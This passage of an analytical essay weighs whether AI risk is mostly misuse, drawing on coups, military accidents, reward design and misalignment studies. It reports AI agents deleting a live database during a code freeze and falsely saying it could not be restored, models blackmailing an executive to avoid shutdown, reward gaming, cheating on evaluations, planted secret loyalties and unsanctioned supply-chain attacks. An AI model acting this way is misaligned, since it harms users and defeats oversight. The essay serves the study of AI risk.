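3. Some people who would do the harm will be able to use those systems.
4. Therefore a person with AI's help will probably do any given harm before an AI system does it alone.

This argument is strong for fraud and hacking. GTG-1002 needed an AI that could do most of the work of a break-in, but not one that could also choose its own targets, avoid inventing results and escape its developer's control. Such a campaign could happen well before anyone had built a system that could do all of that by itself.

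Lazar and colleagues count people who use AI negligently or recklessly as rogue humans. Their argument therefore supports the misuse-only claim only if we exclude those people and can still show that malicious people will get there first.

The third premise depends on who has access to the systems. Developers usually test a new model privately before they release it, when no outside user can reach it. The model can still do harm during testing if its developer lets it act on a computer with some connection to the outside world. In July 2026, for example, an unreleased model under test broke into another company's computers. A dangerous system may therefore be able to act before any malicious customer can use it.

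Developers can also screen customers after releasing a model. Anderljung and Hazell suggest checking users' identities against lists of known scammers and potential terrorists, and cutting off anyone who appears to be misusing the model. This generally requires the developer to keep the model on its own servers, because users who can download a model can often remove its safeguards. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images, a user could disable the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. Screening also fails when people lie about what they are doing, as GTG-1002 did.

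Stricter controls can also hinder legitimate users. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which rejected a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. They warn that restrictions can reduce legitimate use more than misuse, so developers have some reason to let doubtful requests through. Screening will delay some malicious users, but it won't prevent all of them from getting access to powerful AI.

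The third premise also requires somebody to want the harm. Many people want to steal money, but very few want to kill all of humanity, since that would include themselves and everyone they care about. Even most terrorists and dictators want some people to survive and live under their rule or their religion. One person with the right means might be enough to cause extinction, but the argument is still weaker for extinction than for fraud. The statement that Lazar and colleagues were answering was about extinction.

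Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that misuse will probably do serious harm first, not how much of the total harm it will do. For example, if malicious users caused a disaster once every 50 years on average, starting now, and AI systems outside human control caused one every 100 years, starting five years from now, misuse would probably come first. But over the next 30 years, the expected number of disasters would be 0.6 from misuse and 0.25 from uncontrolled systems, so uncontrolled systems would account for about 29% of the total. These rates are invented, and with other rates the share could be much smaller or larger.

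Lazar and colleagues do not claim that misuse is the only AI risk. They want extreme risks from future systems to be part of the discussion without dominating it, and their main concern is what to do now. They thought that most people who had signed the statement believed runaway AI was some way off and would take a significant scientific advance. If so, they argued, more urgent risks should get more weight. The further away runaway AI is, the more sense it makes to deal with malicious and careless people first. If it is only a few years away, we have to prepare for both at about the same time.

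They also argue that institutions that reduce present harms will better prepare society for new harms. This is true of some measures. Good computer security can keep thieves away from a model and also make it harder for the model to escape. But checking a customer's identity does nothing to prevent an accident when the customer is honest.

### Insiders and governments

Screening customers also misses people who control AI without buying it. Lazar and colleagues think the greatest risks from technology have historically come from its owners, who use it to accumulate power and wealth. In *Why They Disagree*, seven speakers similarly fear that a few companies or states will gain control of powerful AI and use it to monitor and subjugate whole populations.

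In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how a small group might use AI to seize a country. Such a group has always needed many soldiers to obey and many officials to keep the government running, and the coup fails if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do the same work, a refusal by soldiers or officials would matter much less.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are especially worried about three possibilities. A head of state or company might replace human staff with AI systems loyal to that leader alone. Someone with access to the training process might give a system secret loyalties before other organisations use it. Or a few people might have exclusive access to systems much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. Nobody has yet taken over a country in any of these ways, so their argument is a forecast based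 on how coups work and on what AI may become able to do.

Whether such a coup counts as misuse by a user depends partly on how it happens. A president who orders military robots to surround the parliament is giving the robots a task, so the president is a user. So is the head of an AI company who directs the company's own model to help seize power. Both intend a result that most people would call harmful.

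Secret loyalties are harder to classify. Suppose an engineer trains a model to obey him in a national crisis, and the army later installs it in its drones. The officers who give the drones their daily tasks mean no harm. If the engineer sends an order when the crisis comes, he becomes a user. But he might instead have trained the model to carry out a coup when the president dies, without further instruction from him. On a generous reading, we could say that he gave the model its task during training, so he was a user all along and the coup is still misuse.

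A defender of the misuse-only claim should probably accept the generous reading. One of the most serious dangers of AI then counts as misuse, which makes it more plausible that misuse is most of the risk. But this also makes the problem harder to solve, because a developer that can refuse to serve a suspicious stranger may not be able to stop its own chief executive.

Governments are hard to screen too. Companies can act against some foreign governments. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that the September 2026 cases included state surveillance, and that Anthropic tied cases of misuse to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. States can also act against each other. Anderljung and Hazell describe how the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022, partly because it considered China to be misusing AI for surveillance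 and human rights abuses. Neither measure protects people from their own government, which may write the rules on misuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend measures that limit everyone, including independent checks for secret loyalties and arrangements that give several institutions access to the most powerful systems.

### Counting intentional risks

The AI Risk Repository, a project based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collects risks from published documents and codes each one by its cause. The first version, from August 2024, contained 777 risks from 43 documents. The researchers coded a little over a third of the risks as intentional, about the same share as unintentional, and the rest as having no clearly specified intent.

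The intentional share can include risks other than misuse. In the repository, a risk is intentional if the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, whether a person or an AI system is pursuing it. The risk that a system deceives its developer to reach its own goal can therefore count as intentional, even if no human wanted that to happen.

The repository also counts descriptions of risks, not disasters. If one document divides fraud into six types and another treats loss of control as a single risk, fraud gets six entries and loss of control gets one. Every entry has the same weight, whether it concerns an embarrassing fake photograph or a pandemic. The roughly equal shares show that people who write about AI risk take both kinds seriously, but not that the two are equally dangerous.

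The MIT project also classifies reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI did harm or nearly did. These are real events, but some kinds of harm are much more likely to be reported than others. Someone who loses her savings to a cloned voice knows she was robbed and may go to the police, while a job applicant rejected because of a flaw in a program may never find out. Some deliberate harm, such as spying, also stays hidden because competent perpetrators try to avoid notice.

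Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts has a more obvious bias. The company looked for accounts that had broken its rules on cyber activity, so the data cannot be used to estimate how often honest users cause harm by accident.

Even a complete record would be a poor guide to rare disasters. A kind of disaster with a 2% chance of happening each year has about an 82% chance of not happening in ten years. Someone who looked only at the record of those years could easily conclude that the danger did not exist.

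## Accidents: harm that nobody intends

An accident is harm from an AI system or its use that no person involved intended, whether or not someone was negligent. Accidents can happen in at least three ways. The system may make a mistake. It may do the task it was given, but people chose the wrong task or left out something that mattered. Or people may rely on output they should have checked. One way to tell these apart is to ask whether a better system, a better-chosen task, or a person checking the output would most easily have prevented the harm. Real accidents often fit more than one of these categories.

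### A coding agent deletes a live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs software on instructions in plain English. Fortune and The Register reported at the time that Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing without his permission. The agent nevertheless ran a command that erased the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

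Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began separating customers' development databases from their live ones. The agent had made a mistake, but Replit had also given it access to the live database, and the freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, which no technical control enforced.

Why the agent ran the command is unclear. It later wrote that it had panicked, but this is weak evidence, because a language model that someone asks for an explanation will produce a plausible one whether or not it is true. It may have lost track of the instruction or misjudged what the command would do. (Agents that knowingly exceed their limits are a further problem.)

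Nobody intended harm in this case. Lemkin wanted a working application, Replit wanted a satisfied customer, and no outsider interfered, so removing malicious users would not have prevented the harm. Lemkin recovered his data, so a defender of the misuse-only claim can fairly call the harm trivial. But the recovery was luck, not a result of how the agent behaved. An agent working at a hospital could have destroyed the only copy of its patients' records with the same command.

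### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation later described it anonymously to Bloomberg News. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives their account, in which many small, preventable failures led to the strike.

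The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, American intelligence databases still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. For years, satellite images had shown walls around the school, separate entrances and a playground. An intelligence analyst noted some of these changes as early as 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The military's civilian-protection units, which had lost staff to cuts, never reviewed the site.

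The planners were also in a hurry. The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming assault, and the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. At half an hour per target, rechecking them all would have taken 500 hours of work.

AI was involved through the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images with other intelligence and helps planners find and rank targets. Officials cited in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* said that some staff at Central Command, which carried out the strike, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

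Others, including former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blame humans for the strike, as Albergotti (2026) reported in March in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon project behind Maven, thinks a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. No published evidence shows that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school, and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans kept the final say over targets.

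These accounts can be reconciled. The record was wrong and Maven worked from it, but nobody has shown that Maven misread it. Some staff wanted software that would both find targets and warn them about stale information, but Palantir says Maven was never meant to give those warnings. So Minab looks like a case of a badly specified task as well as too much reliance on a system. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, criticizes the task more broadly in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). He says that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that the systems do not address whether more strikes bring victory. After the strike, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind each target and flag inconsistencies. If those tools work, the company could perhaps have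 added such checks to Maven earlier.

How much difference AI made is uncertain, because an old record can mislead people without any AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The US government said planners had mistaken the embassy for a Yugoslav arms agency, and that their databases still had the embassy at its old address. If the officials are right about Minab, AI let the military go through targets much faster and gave some staff the false impression that somebody or something had checked the targets. The Pentagon's full report could still show otherwise. In October 2026, officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

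The good-intentions test is harder to apply here because a missile strike is meant to harm someone. The planners intended to use deadly force against what they took to be a military site. But nothing in the officials' account suggests that they intended to kill schoolchildren, and they would presumably have taken the school off the list if they had known what it was. The harm that made Minab a disaster was therefore unintended.

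There would have been no strike if nobody had intended any harm, but counting it as misuse for that reason stretches the misuse-only claim to cover every army, including one defending its country against an invasion. Such an army can also fire at a school because of an old record in its database, and screening its soldiers for bad intentions would not correct the record.

Even if one objects to the war itself and calls every strike in it misuse, the children's deaths were a mistake, unlike the deaths of Iranian soldiers, which were intended. A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and at a second site. But an attack can be indiscriminate because the people who launch it take too little care to tell civilians from soldiers, even if they don't want civilians to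 die.

### False intelligence about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode on CNN that September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and found it was false.

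An analyst at Special Operations Command had given a chatbot information about the ship's cargo manifest. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, which retells CNN's story, the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into an intelligence report. This second step may have mattered as much as the first, because decision-makers are used to treating reports in the standard format as reliable, as Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out. The chatbot's guess now looked like any other piece of intelligence, and readers could not see how little work had gone into it.

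The chatbot made the original error, but people relied on it too much. A closer look stopped the operation. People often stop paying attention to a machine that is usually right, as the safety driver did in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Some intelligence officials told CNN that the rapid adoption of AI also pressures analysts to produce reports faster, which leaves less time for checking. One source said that similar false outputs had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies.

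The story relies on anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command in the Pacific that supplied the original intelligence answered CNN's questions. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* adds that nobody has said what checks the report went through, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. If the analyst knew and sent the report anyway, that was deliberate deception and possibly misuse, but no source has alleged this.

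According to the reported facts, everyone involved was trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, so nobody intended the danger. The danger was still large, even if the source who said that the report "almost started a war" was exaggerating. China might have only protested, but armed Americans boarding a Chinese ship on false grounds could have led to shooting.

Both military cases are imperfect evidence against the misuse-only claim, because AI's share in causing the many deaths at Minab is disputed and the ship error, which AI plainly caused, hurt nobody. Still, defending the claim requires believing that errors like the chatbot's will almost never kill people as the one at Minab did, even though the chatbot's error led to aircraft being sent up.

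### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

Even the American military, which has more rules and layers of approval than almost any other organisation, can fail to catch such errors early. The sociologist Charles Perrow explained in *Normal Accidents* (1984) why careful organisations still have disasters. His main example was the partial meltdown of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979.

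Perrow observes that small things go wrong all the time in any large system. Parts break and people misread instructions, mostly with no serious result. These failures become dangerous when a system has what he calls interactive complexity, meaning that its parts can affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel seemed to show that the valve was closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Another instrument suggested that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, which made sense given the information they had.

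The other condition is tight coupling, which means that one step follows another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone understands it. A reactor is tightly coupled because its fuel keeps producing heat even after the operators shut it down. A university is complex too, but it is loosely coupled. If two departments book the same lecture hall, there is usually time to find another room.

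Perrow argued that in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, some combination of small failures will eventually get past every defence. He called such accidents normal because they follow from the way the system is built, though they may be rare. He also thought that no way of managing these systems fully works, because complexity requires people on the spot to be free to improvise, while tight coupling requires them to strictly follow preset procedures.

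Adding safeguards may not solve the problem, because a safeguard is another part that can fail. A system with 10 parts has 45 pairs of parts that might affect each other, and adding one safeguard raises the number to 55. Most of those pairs will be harmless, but engineers have to anticipate the ones that aren't. The designers of the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit added a safety feature late, and in 1966 a piece of metal from it came loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused some of the fuel to melt.

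Safeguards can also fail together. Suppose two reviewers each miss one bad target in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in 10,000. But if both consult the same outdated database, they will make the same mistake, and the second reviewer adds almost nothing. The second reviewer may even make things worse if the first takes less care because somebody else will check.

Maven's use in the Iran war fits much of this. The analyst's note from 2019, the targeting database and the software were parts of one process, but the note could not reach the database. Staff who expected Maven to catch old information had no obvious sign that it wouldn't. With more than 1,000 strikes in a day, there was also little time for anyone to discover the misunderstanding.

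The fit is not complete, however. A wrong database entry is a simple failure, much less strange than the chain of events at Three Mile Island. The coupling was also tight mainly because the government wanted it to be. People chose the pace of the air campaign, whereas a reactor's heat comes from physics, and a commander who was unsure about one building could have left it for the next day.

### Whether well-run organisations can prevent them

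Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, took a more hopeful view than Perrow. They studied organisations that run dangerous and complicated systems with very few serious accidents, such as air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers, and called them high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, jets land and take off within a few metres of fuel, weapons and crew. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts reported in 1987 that even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck has the authority and the duty to stop flight operations if they see something wrong. The crews train constantly, and several people watch each important step. In an emergency, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, which is meant to solve Perrow's dilemma about improvisation and obedience.

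The sociologist Andrew Hopkins questioned whether Perrow's theory was needed to explain even Three Mile Island. A similar valve had stuck open in 1977 at Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors saw the danger, but their warning did not reach the staff at Three Mile Island. In Hopkins's view, the accident was an ordinary management failure that a better-run company would have prevented. Minab looks similar, since an analyst had noticed the changes at the site seven years before the strike but nothing came of it. Central Command could have connected the two systems or kept more people to review sites for civilians. The officials who called the failures preventable in effect agreed with Hopkins.

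The false report about the ship also gives the optimists some support, because somebody checked it in time. But it's hard to know whether that was due to good organisation or luck. Scott Sagan compared the two theories in his study of accidents with American nuclear weapons and sided more with Perrow, partly because organisations hide their near misses and so fail to learn from them. The false report about the ship became public only through CNN's anonymous sources.

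It is also doubtful that military users of AI already resemble the crew of an aircraft carrier. Carrier crews have had decades to learn the same basic routine, while AI companies replace their models every few months. The Indian Express reports that different parts of the US government use different AI systems under different rules. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million defence personnel used GenAI.mil, the defence department's own AI service, within five months. Very few of them can have had training like that of a flight-deck crew.

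This disagreement matters a great deal for how to prevent accidents, but it gives little support to the misuse-only claim, because neither theory gives any reason to think that good intentions are enough. If Perrow is right, some accidents will happen even when everyone is honest and careful. If the Berkeley group is right, honest people can prevent most of them, but only with expensive training, enough staff and a willingness to stop work.

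### Negligence and the word "accident"

Some people who worry about AI dislike the word "accident" for a different reason. The machine-learning researcher Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argued that the word excuses developers and companies too easily. ("X-risk" is existential risk, roughly the risk of human extinction or something as bad.) He thinks "accident" suggests harm that nobody could have foreseen, when the real danger is an obvious risk that people failed to take seriously. He expects reckless and negligent use of AI by people who should know better, including some who do know the risks. In the discussion that followed, he wrote that a known side effect is not an accident.

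Krueger thinks "misuse" is also a misleading word for these cases, because it suggests a villain who achieves exactly the harm he wanted, and hardly anyone wants to destroy the world. In his view, most people are only somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everybody for a large benefit to themselves. He compares the problem to climate change and would rather call most of the risk structural. He mainly objects to sorting every danger into either accident or misuse.

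Rohin Shah, lead author of the Google DeepMind paper that sorts AI risks by who has bad intent, replied that with products, "accident" suggests that someone is to blame. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, and they blame Boeing for them. To him, "structural" suggests that nobody in particular did wrong. He agreed with Krueger that outside the context of products, "accident" can make people seem blameless.

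Deliberate misconduct can lead to harm that nobody intends, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to deceive the US aviation regulator about that software, but nobody at Boeing wanted the aircraft to crash.

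Krueger thought Shah had a good point but still worried that if people call these events accidents, they may conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push developers to be less careful. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher in the discussion, found Krueger's understanding of "accident" strange. He noted that President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island had the word in its title and still assigned plenty of blame. A driver who crashes into a shop after closing his eyes on a dare has also had an accident, and people will blame him for it.

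Much of this disagreement is about what a word suggests, and Shah and Byrnes seem right about ordinary English. More importantly, Krueger is right that people often know about a risk and take it anyway. The officials who cut civilian-protection staff before a war, or who shortened the time for checking targets, may have known that mistakes would become more likely. If they did, they were reckless and perhaps deserve punishment. But accepting a risk that civilians would die is different from using AI in order to kill them.

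Shah's view leads to the same conclusion. One can blame Replit for giving an agent access to a live database, Central Command for failing to verify a target, and the analyst for passing on a chatbot's answer. But none of them wanted the harm, and screening users for malice would not have stopped any of them.

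## Systems that act against their operators' intentions

In the accidents described so far, software made a mistake or people relied on it for something it could not do. A system can also cause harm while working competently, by pursuing something its operator did not want or using means its operator would have forbidden. This takes much less autonomy than a machine that develops desires and rebels would have. Some defenders of the misuse-only claim dismiss this kind of misalignment as science fiction, often with such a machine in mind.

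### Three degrees of autonomy

A system can act without supervision, choose its own means, or pursue ends that nobody set. A thermostat acts without supervision when it turns on the heating while everyone is asleep, but it follows a rule that its maker wrote. If a manager asks an AI agent to cut storage costs, the agent also chooses the means, such as compressing files or canceling a backup. If the same agent began hiding copies of itself so that nobody could replace it, for reasons unrelated to storage, it would be pursuing an end that neither the manager nor the developer had set.

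In the GTG-1002 campaign, the hackers set the goal, but the agent worked unsupervised and chose many of its own methods. An honest operator's agent can also work this way, and it may choose harmful methods to reach a harmless goal. So people who say that AI has no goals of its own are answering only the worry that AI will pursue goals nobody gave it.

It can be hard to tell from an agent's behavior whether it is pursuing something as a means or as an end. An agent that resists being switched off may be doing so only to finish its task. If so, it should stop resisting when the task is done, whereas an agent that had acquired survival as an end would keep resisting. An operator who has seen an agent resist only once cannot tell which kind it is.

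### How training produces behaviour nobody wanted

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program or a person scores each attempt at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This score, called the reward, is the only information the system gets from this process about what its developers want.

The reward has to be something the developers can measure, so it is usually a stand-in for what they want. Suppose a company trains an agent to answer customers' complaints and rewards it for each complaint that stays closed for a day. The agent can investigate a complaint properly, which takes ten minutes and closes the complaint 90% of the time. Or it can send a standard reply in one minute. Half the customers who get the standard reply give up, but it solves the problem for only 5% of them. In an hour, the two methods give these results:

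| Method | Complaints handled | Complaints closed (rewarded) | Problems solved (wanted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate properly | 6 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Send a standard reply | 60 | 30 | 3 |

Training will favour the standard reply because it earns more than five times the reward, even though it solves little more than half as many problems. The company wanted to help its customers, and the agent does not aim to harm them. If the company notices the problem, it can change the reward, perhaps by basing it on how satisfied customers say they are. But satisfaction is also only a stand-in for helping customers, and an agent could raise it by promising refunds that the company will never pay.

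Real systems have done similar things. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini of the philosophical arguments about catastrophic risk, describes a system trained to play a boat-racing video game. The researchers rewarded it for points, which seemed a reasonable measure of racing well, but it learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of winning the race.

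The computer scientist Stuart Russell has described the general problem mathematically. If a system controls *n* quantities but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*, the system will often push the remaining quantities to extreme values. Doing so doesn't lower its score on the objective and may raise it slightly. In the complaints example, the objective omits the time spent on each customer, so training drives that time down to a minute. If the objective omits something people care about, such as clean air, the result could be much worse than a bad reply to a complaint.

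An AI system may learn the wrong goal even when its reward measures the right thing. Bales and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Rohin Shah and others trained a system to collect virtual apples while avoiding attacks by monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which protected it. When the researchers moved it to a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields, although this was now a waste of effort. During training, always collecting shields had earned much the same reward as collecting them only when there were monsters about, so the system had not learned the difference.

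These examples are harmless, and the developers could see what had gone wrong by watching the screen. Mistakes are harder to spot when an agent takes hundreds of steps on a computer, particularly if it misbehaves only in situations that never came up in training. The problem has persisted as models have improved. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of models' cybersecurity abilities.

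### Bostrom's argument

The best-known argument connecting failures like the circling boat to a threat to humanity comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The first part, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, so he sees no contradiction in a brilliant system whose only final goal is to count grains of sand. The second part, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that systems with very different final goals would have reasons to take many of the same intermediate steps.

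A system whose only goal is to calculate decimals of pi has a reason to stay switched on and to acquire more computers, although nobody gave it either aim. If it produces a billion digits a day, it will have produced a billion if its operator switches it off after one day and 365 billion if it runs for a year. With ten times as many computers, it would produce ten times as many digits. The same reasoning applies to a system that looks for new medicines or audits tax returns.

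Bostrom lists five such steps. A system with a goal that lies in the future generally has reason to:

- keep itself in operation;
- prevent changes to its final goals, since a system that somebody reprograms to calculate square roots will produce fewer digits of pi;
- improve its own reasoning and knowledge;
- develop better technology;
- acquire resources.

Modest goals don't necessarily avoid the problem. In a footnote, Bostrom considers a system whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check that there really were 32. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but if using extra resources had no downside and the system had no better use for them, it would have no reason to stop.

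Bostrom qualifies this argument in several ways. A system might have reason to change its goals, for instance to make others trust its promises. Acquiring resources may not be worthwhile if technology is poor or if rivals already own everything. And even if we know that a system has a reason to acquire resources, we cannot infer from this how it would do so. But he warns against taking comfort from good behaviour alone, because a system may cooperate with people only because cooperation currently serves its goal, and it would stop if harming them served the goal better.

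One serious objection, which Bales and colleagues take from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, is that both theses are about possible goals, while safety depends on the goals that future systems will actually have. Developers train systems on human writing, to do jobs that people will pay for, and correct much of the behaviour they dislike. A system trained in this way might give as much weight to its operator's permission as to finishing the job. If so, Bostrom's theses could both be true and we would still learn little from them about the systems that companies are going to build.

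The objection seems right but limited. Bostrom's argument shows that a harmless goal is not enough to make a very capable system safe, but not that dangerous systems are likely. But Goertzel's point is reassuring only if developers can reliably instil the goals they want, and the boat and the shields are evidence that they sometimes cannot. Companies also reward their agents heavily for finishing tasks, and being switched off or refused access hinders almost any task. Experiments are needed to find out whether training teaches agents to respect those limits anyway.

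### Machines with no will of their own

Some critics think experiments are beside the point, because a machine cannot want anything. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* quotes two of them at length. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the dangers of advanced AI and disagrees with both. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that AI is a tool and not a threat, and that people who feared it had underestimated how hard it would be to build "sentient volitional intelligence". The philosopher John Searle, reviewing a later book by Bostrom, gave a more explicit argument:

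1. A machine that set out to destroy us would need a real motive.
2. Without consciousness there are no real motives.
3. Computers are not conscious.
4. Therefore computers will not set out on their own to destroy us.

Searle applied the same reasoning to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In his view, Deep Blue did not literally play chess, because it was not conscious of playing anything.

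The usual reply accepts all of this for the sake of argument but denies that it matters. Deep Blue picked moves that led to winning positions well enough to beat Kasparov, whether or not we call that playing. Russell, answering Brooks and others, wrote that the main concern is "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", where quality depends on whatever objective people have given the system. A system that reliably finds effective means to a badly chosen objective can do harm without malice.

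MIRI gives the example of Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 when faulty code in its trading software made millions of unintended trades in 45 minutes. The software had no motives in Searle's sense, so the case shows that software can do harm without a will. But because the software was much cruder than the systems that worry Bostrom, the case is not evidence that software will work out clever ways of doing harm.

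Searle's argument does not support the misuse-only claim. If a machine cannot intend anything, then nobody intends the harm it does while serving a well-meaning user. That harm is an unintended risk, not misuse, which requires a malicious person. The argument may still matter for other questions, such as whether we can blame a machine or owe it anything.

Saying that an agent "wants" to stay switched on, or "decides" to deceive its operator, can simply be shorthand for what the agent tends to do and what its outputs tend to cause. The experiments below don't depend on the agent wanting or deciding in any stronger sense.

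### Blackmail in an imaginary company

*Agentic Misalignment*, a study Anthropic published in June 2025, gave each of 16 leading models from several developers a harmless business goal and control of an email account at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at five o'clock that afternoon, but nobody told it to use this information.

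Many of the models threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers varied the story, they found that either the threat of replacement or a conflict between the assigned goal and the company's new plans was enough to produce harmful behaviour in some models. When they removed both, the models did not blackmail anyone. Explicit instructions not to do such things reduced the blackmail but did not end it.

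This looks much like what Bostrom predicted, since a system with an ordinary goal acted to keep itself running. But the researchers had set up the scenario in a way that strongly favored blackmail. They included few emails about anything else, so the affair and the shutdown stood out, and they closed off the gentler ways of achieving the goal. Language models also learn from huge quantities of fiction, in which a secret revealed early usually matters later. Anthropic said it knew of no case of a model behaving this way in real use. Developers have since released much newer models, so the percentages are weak evidence about the models people use today.

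Still, no user in the fictional company wanted anyone blackmailed. If an agent did the same at a real company, screening staff for bad intentions would not prevent it.

### Bad code and bad advice

A second experiment from 2025 examined the effects of training itself. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a narrow set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws and did not mention them. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world.

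The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected. These answers included dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to those questions. The fine-tuned model gave them much less often on a broader set of questions, and the effect was weaker in some other models.

Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same flawed code when the user in each example requested it for a computer security class. The flaws alone were therefore not responsible. One plausible explanation is that training on code that secretly harms the user strengthened a more general habit in the model, roughly that of playing a character who means people harm.

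The experiment by Betley and colleagues shows that training can change a model's behaviour in areas where its developer never meant to change anything and might not think to look. However, the fine-tuned model only talked about enslaving humanity, which is very different from attempting it. Its training set was also made up almost entirely of bad examples, which a careful developer would be unlikely to use by mistake. A defender of the misuse-only claim might add that deliberately training a model to write unsafe code is itself misuse. But the researchers were not trying to produce a model that praised slavery, and the result surprised them.

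### Attacks that nobody asked for

In September 2026 AISI published a test of whether GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest flagship model, and two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, would carry out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks. In such an attack, the attacker plants harmful code in software that the real target, and usually many other people, will install. According to *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI based the test on recent cases in which models had attacked real software projects in this way.

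The researchers gave each model a difficult cybersecurity challenge, a normal way to measure skill. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding's post for the security company Socket, describes an earlier round of the same institute's tests. Previous attempts at the challenge had failed. An internet connection seemed to be available by chance, but other AI models simulated all the output of the agent's tools, so it could not reach any real network. For the September report, AISI had also switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block dangerous cyber activity.

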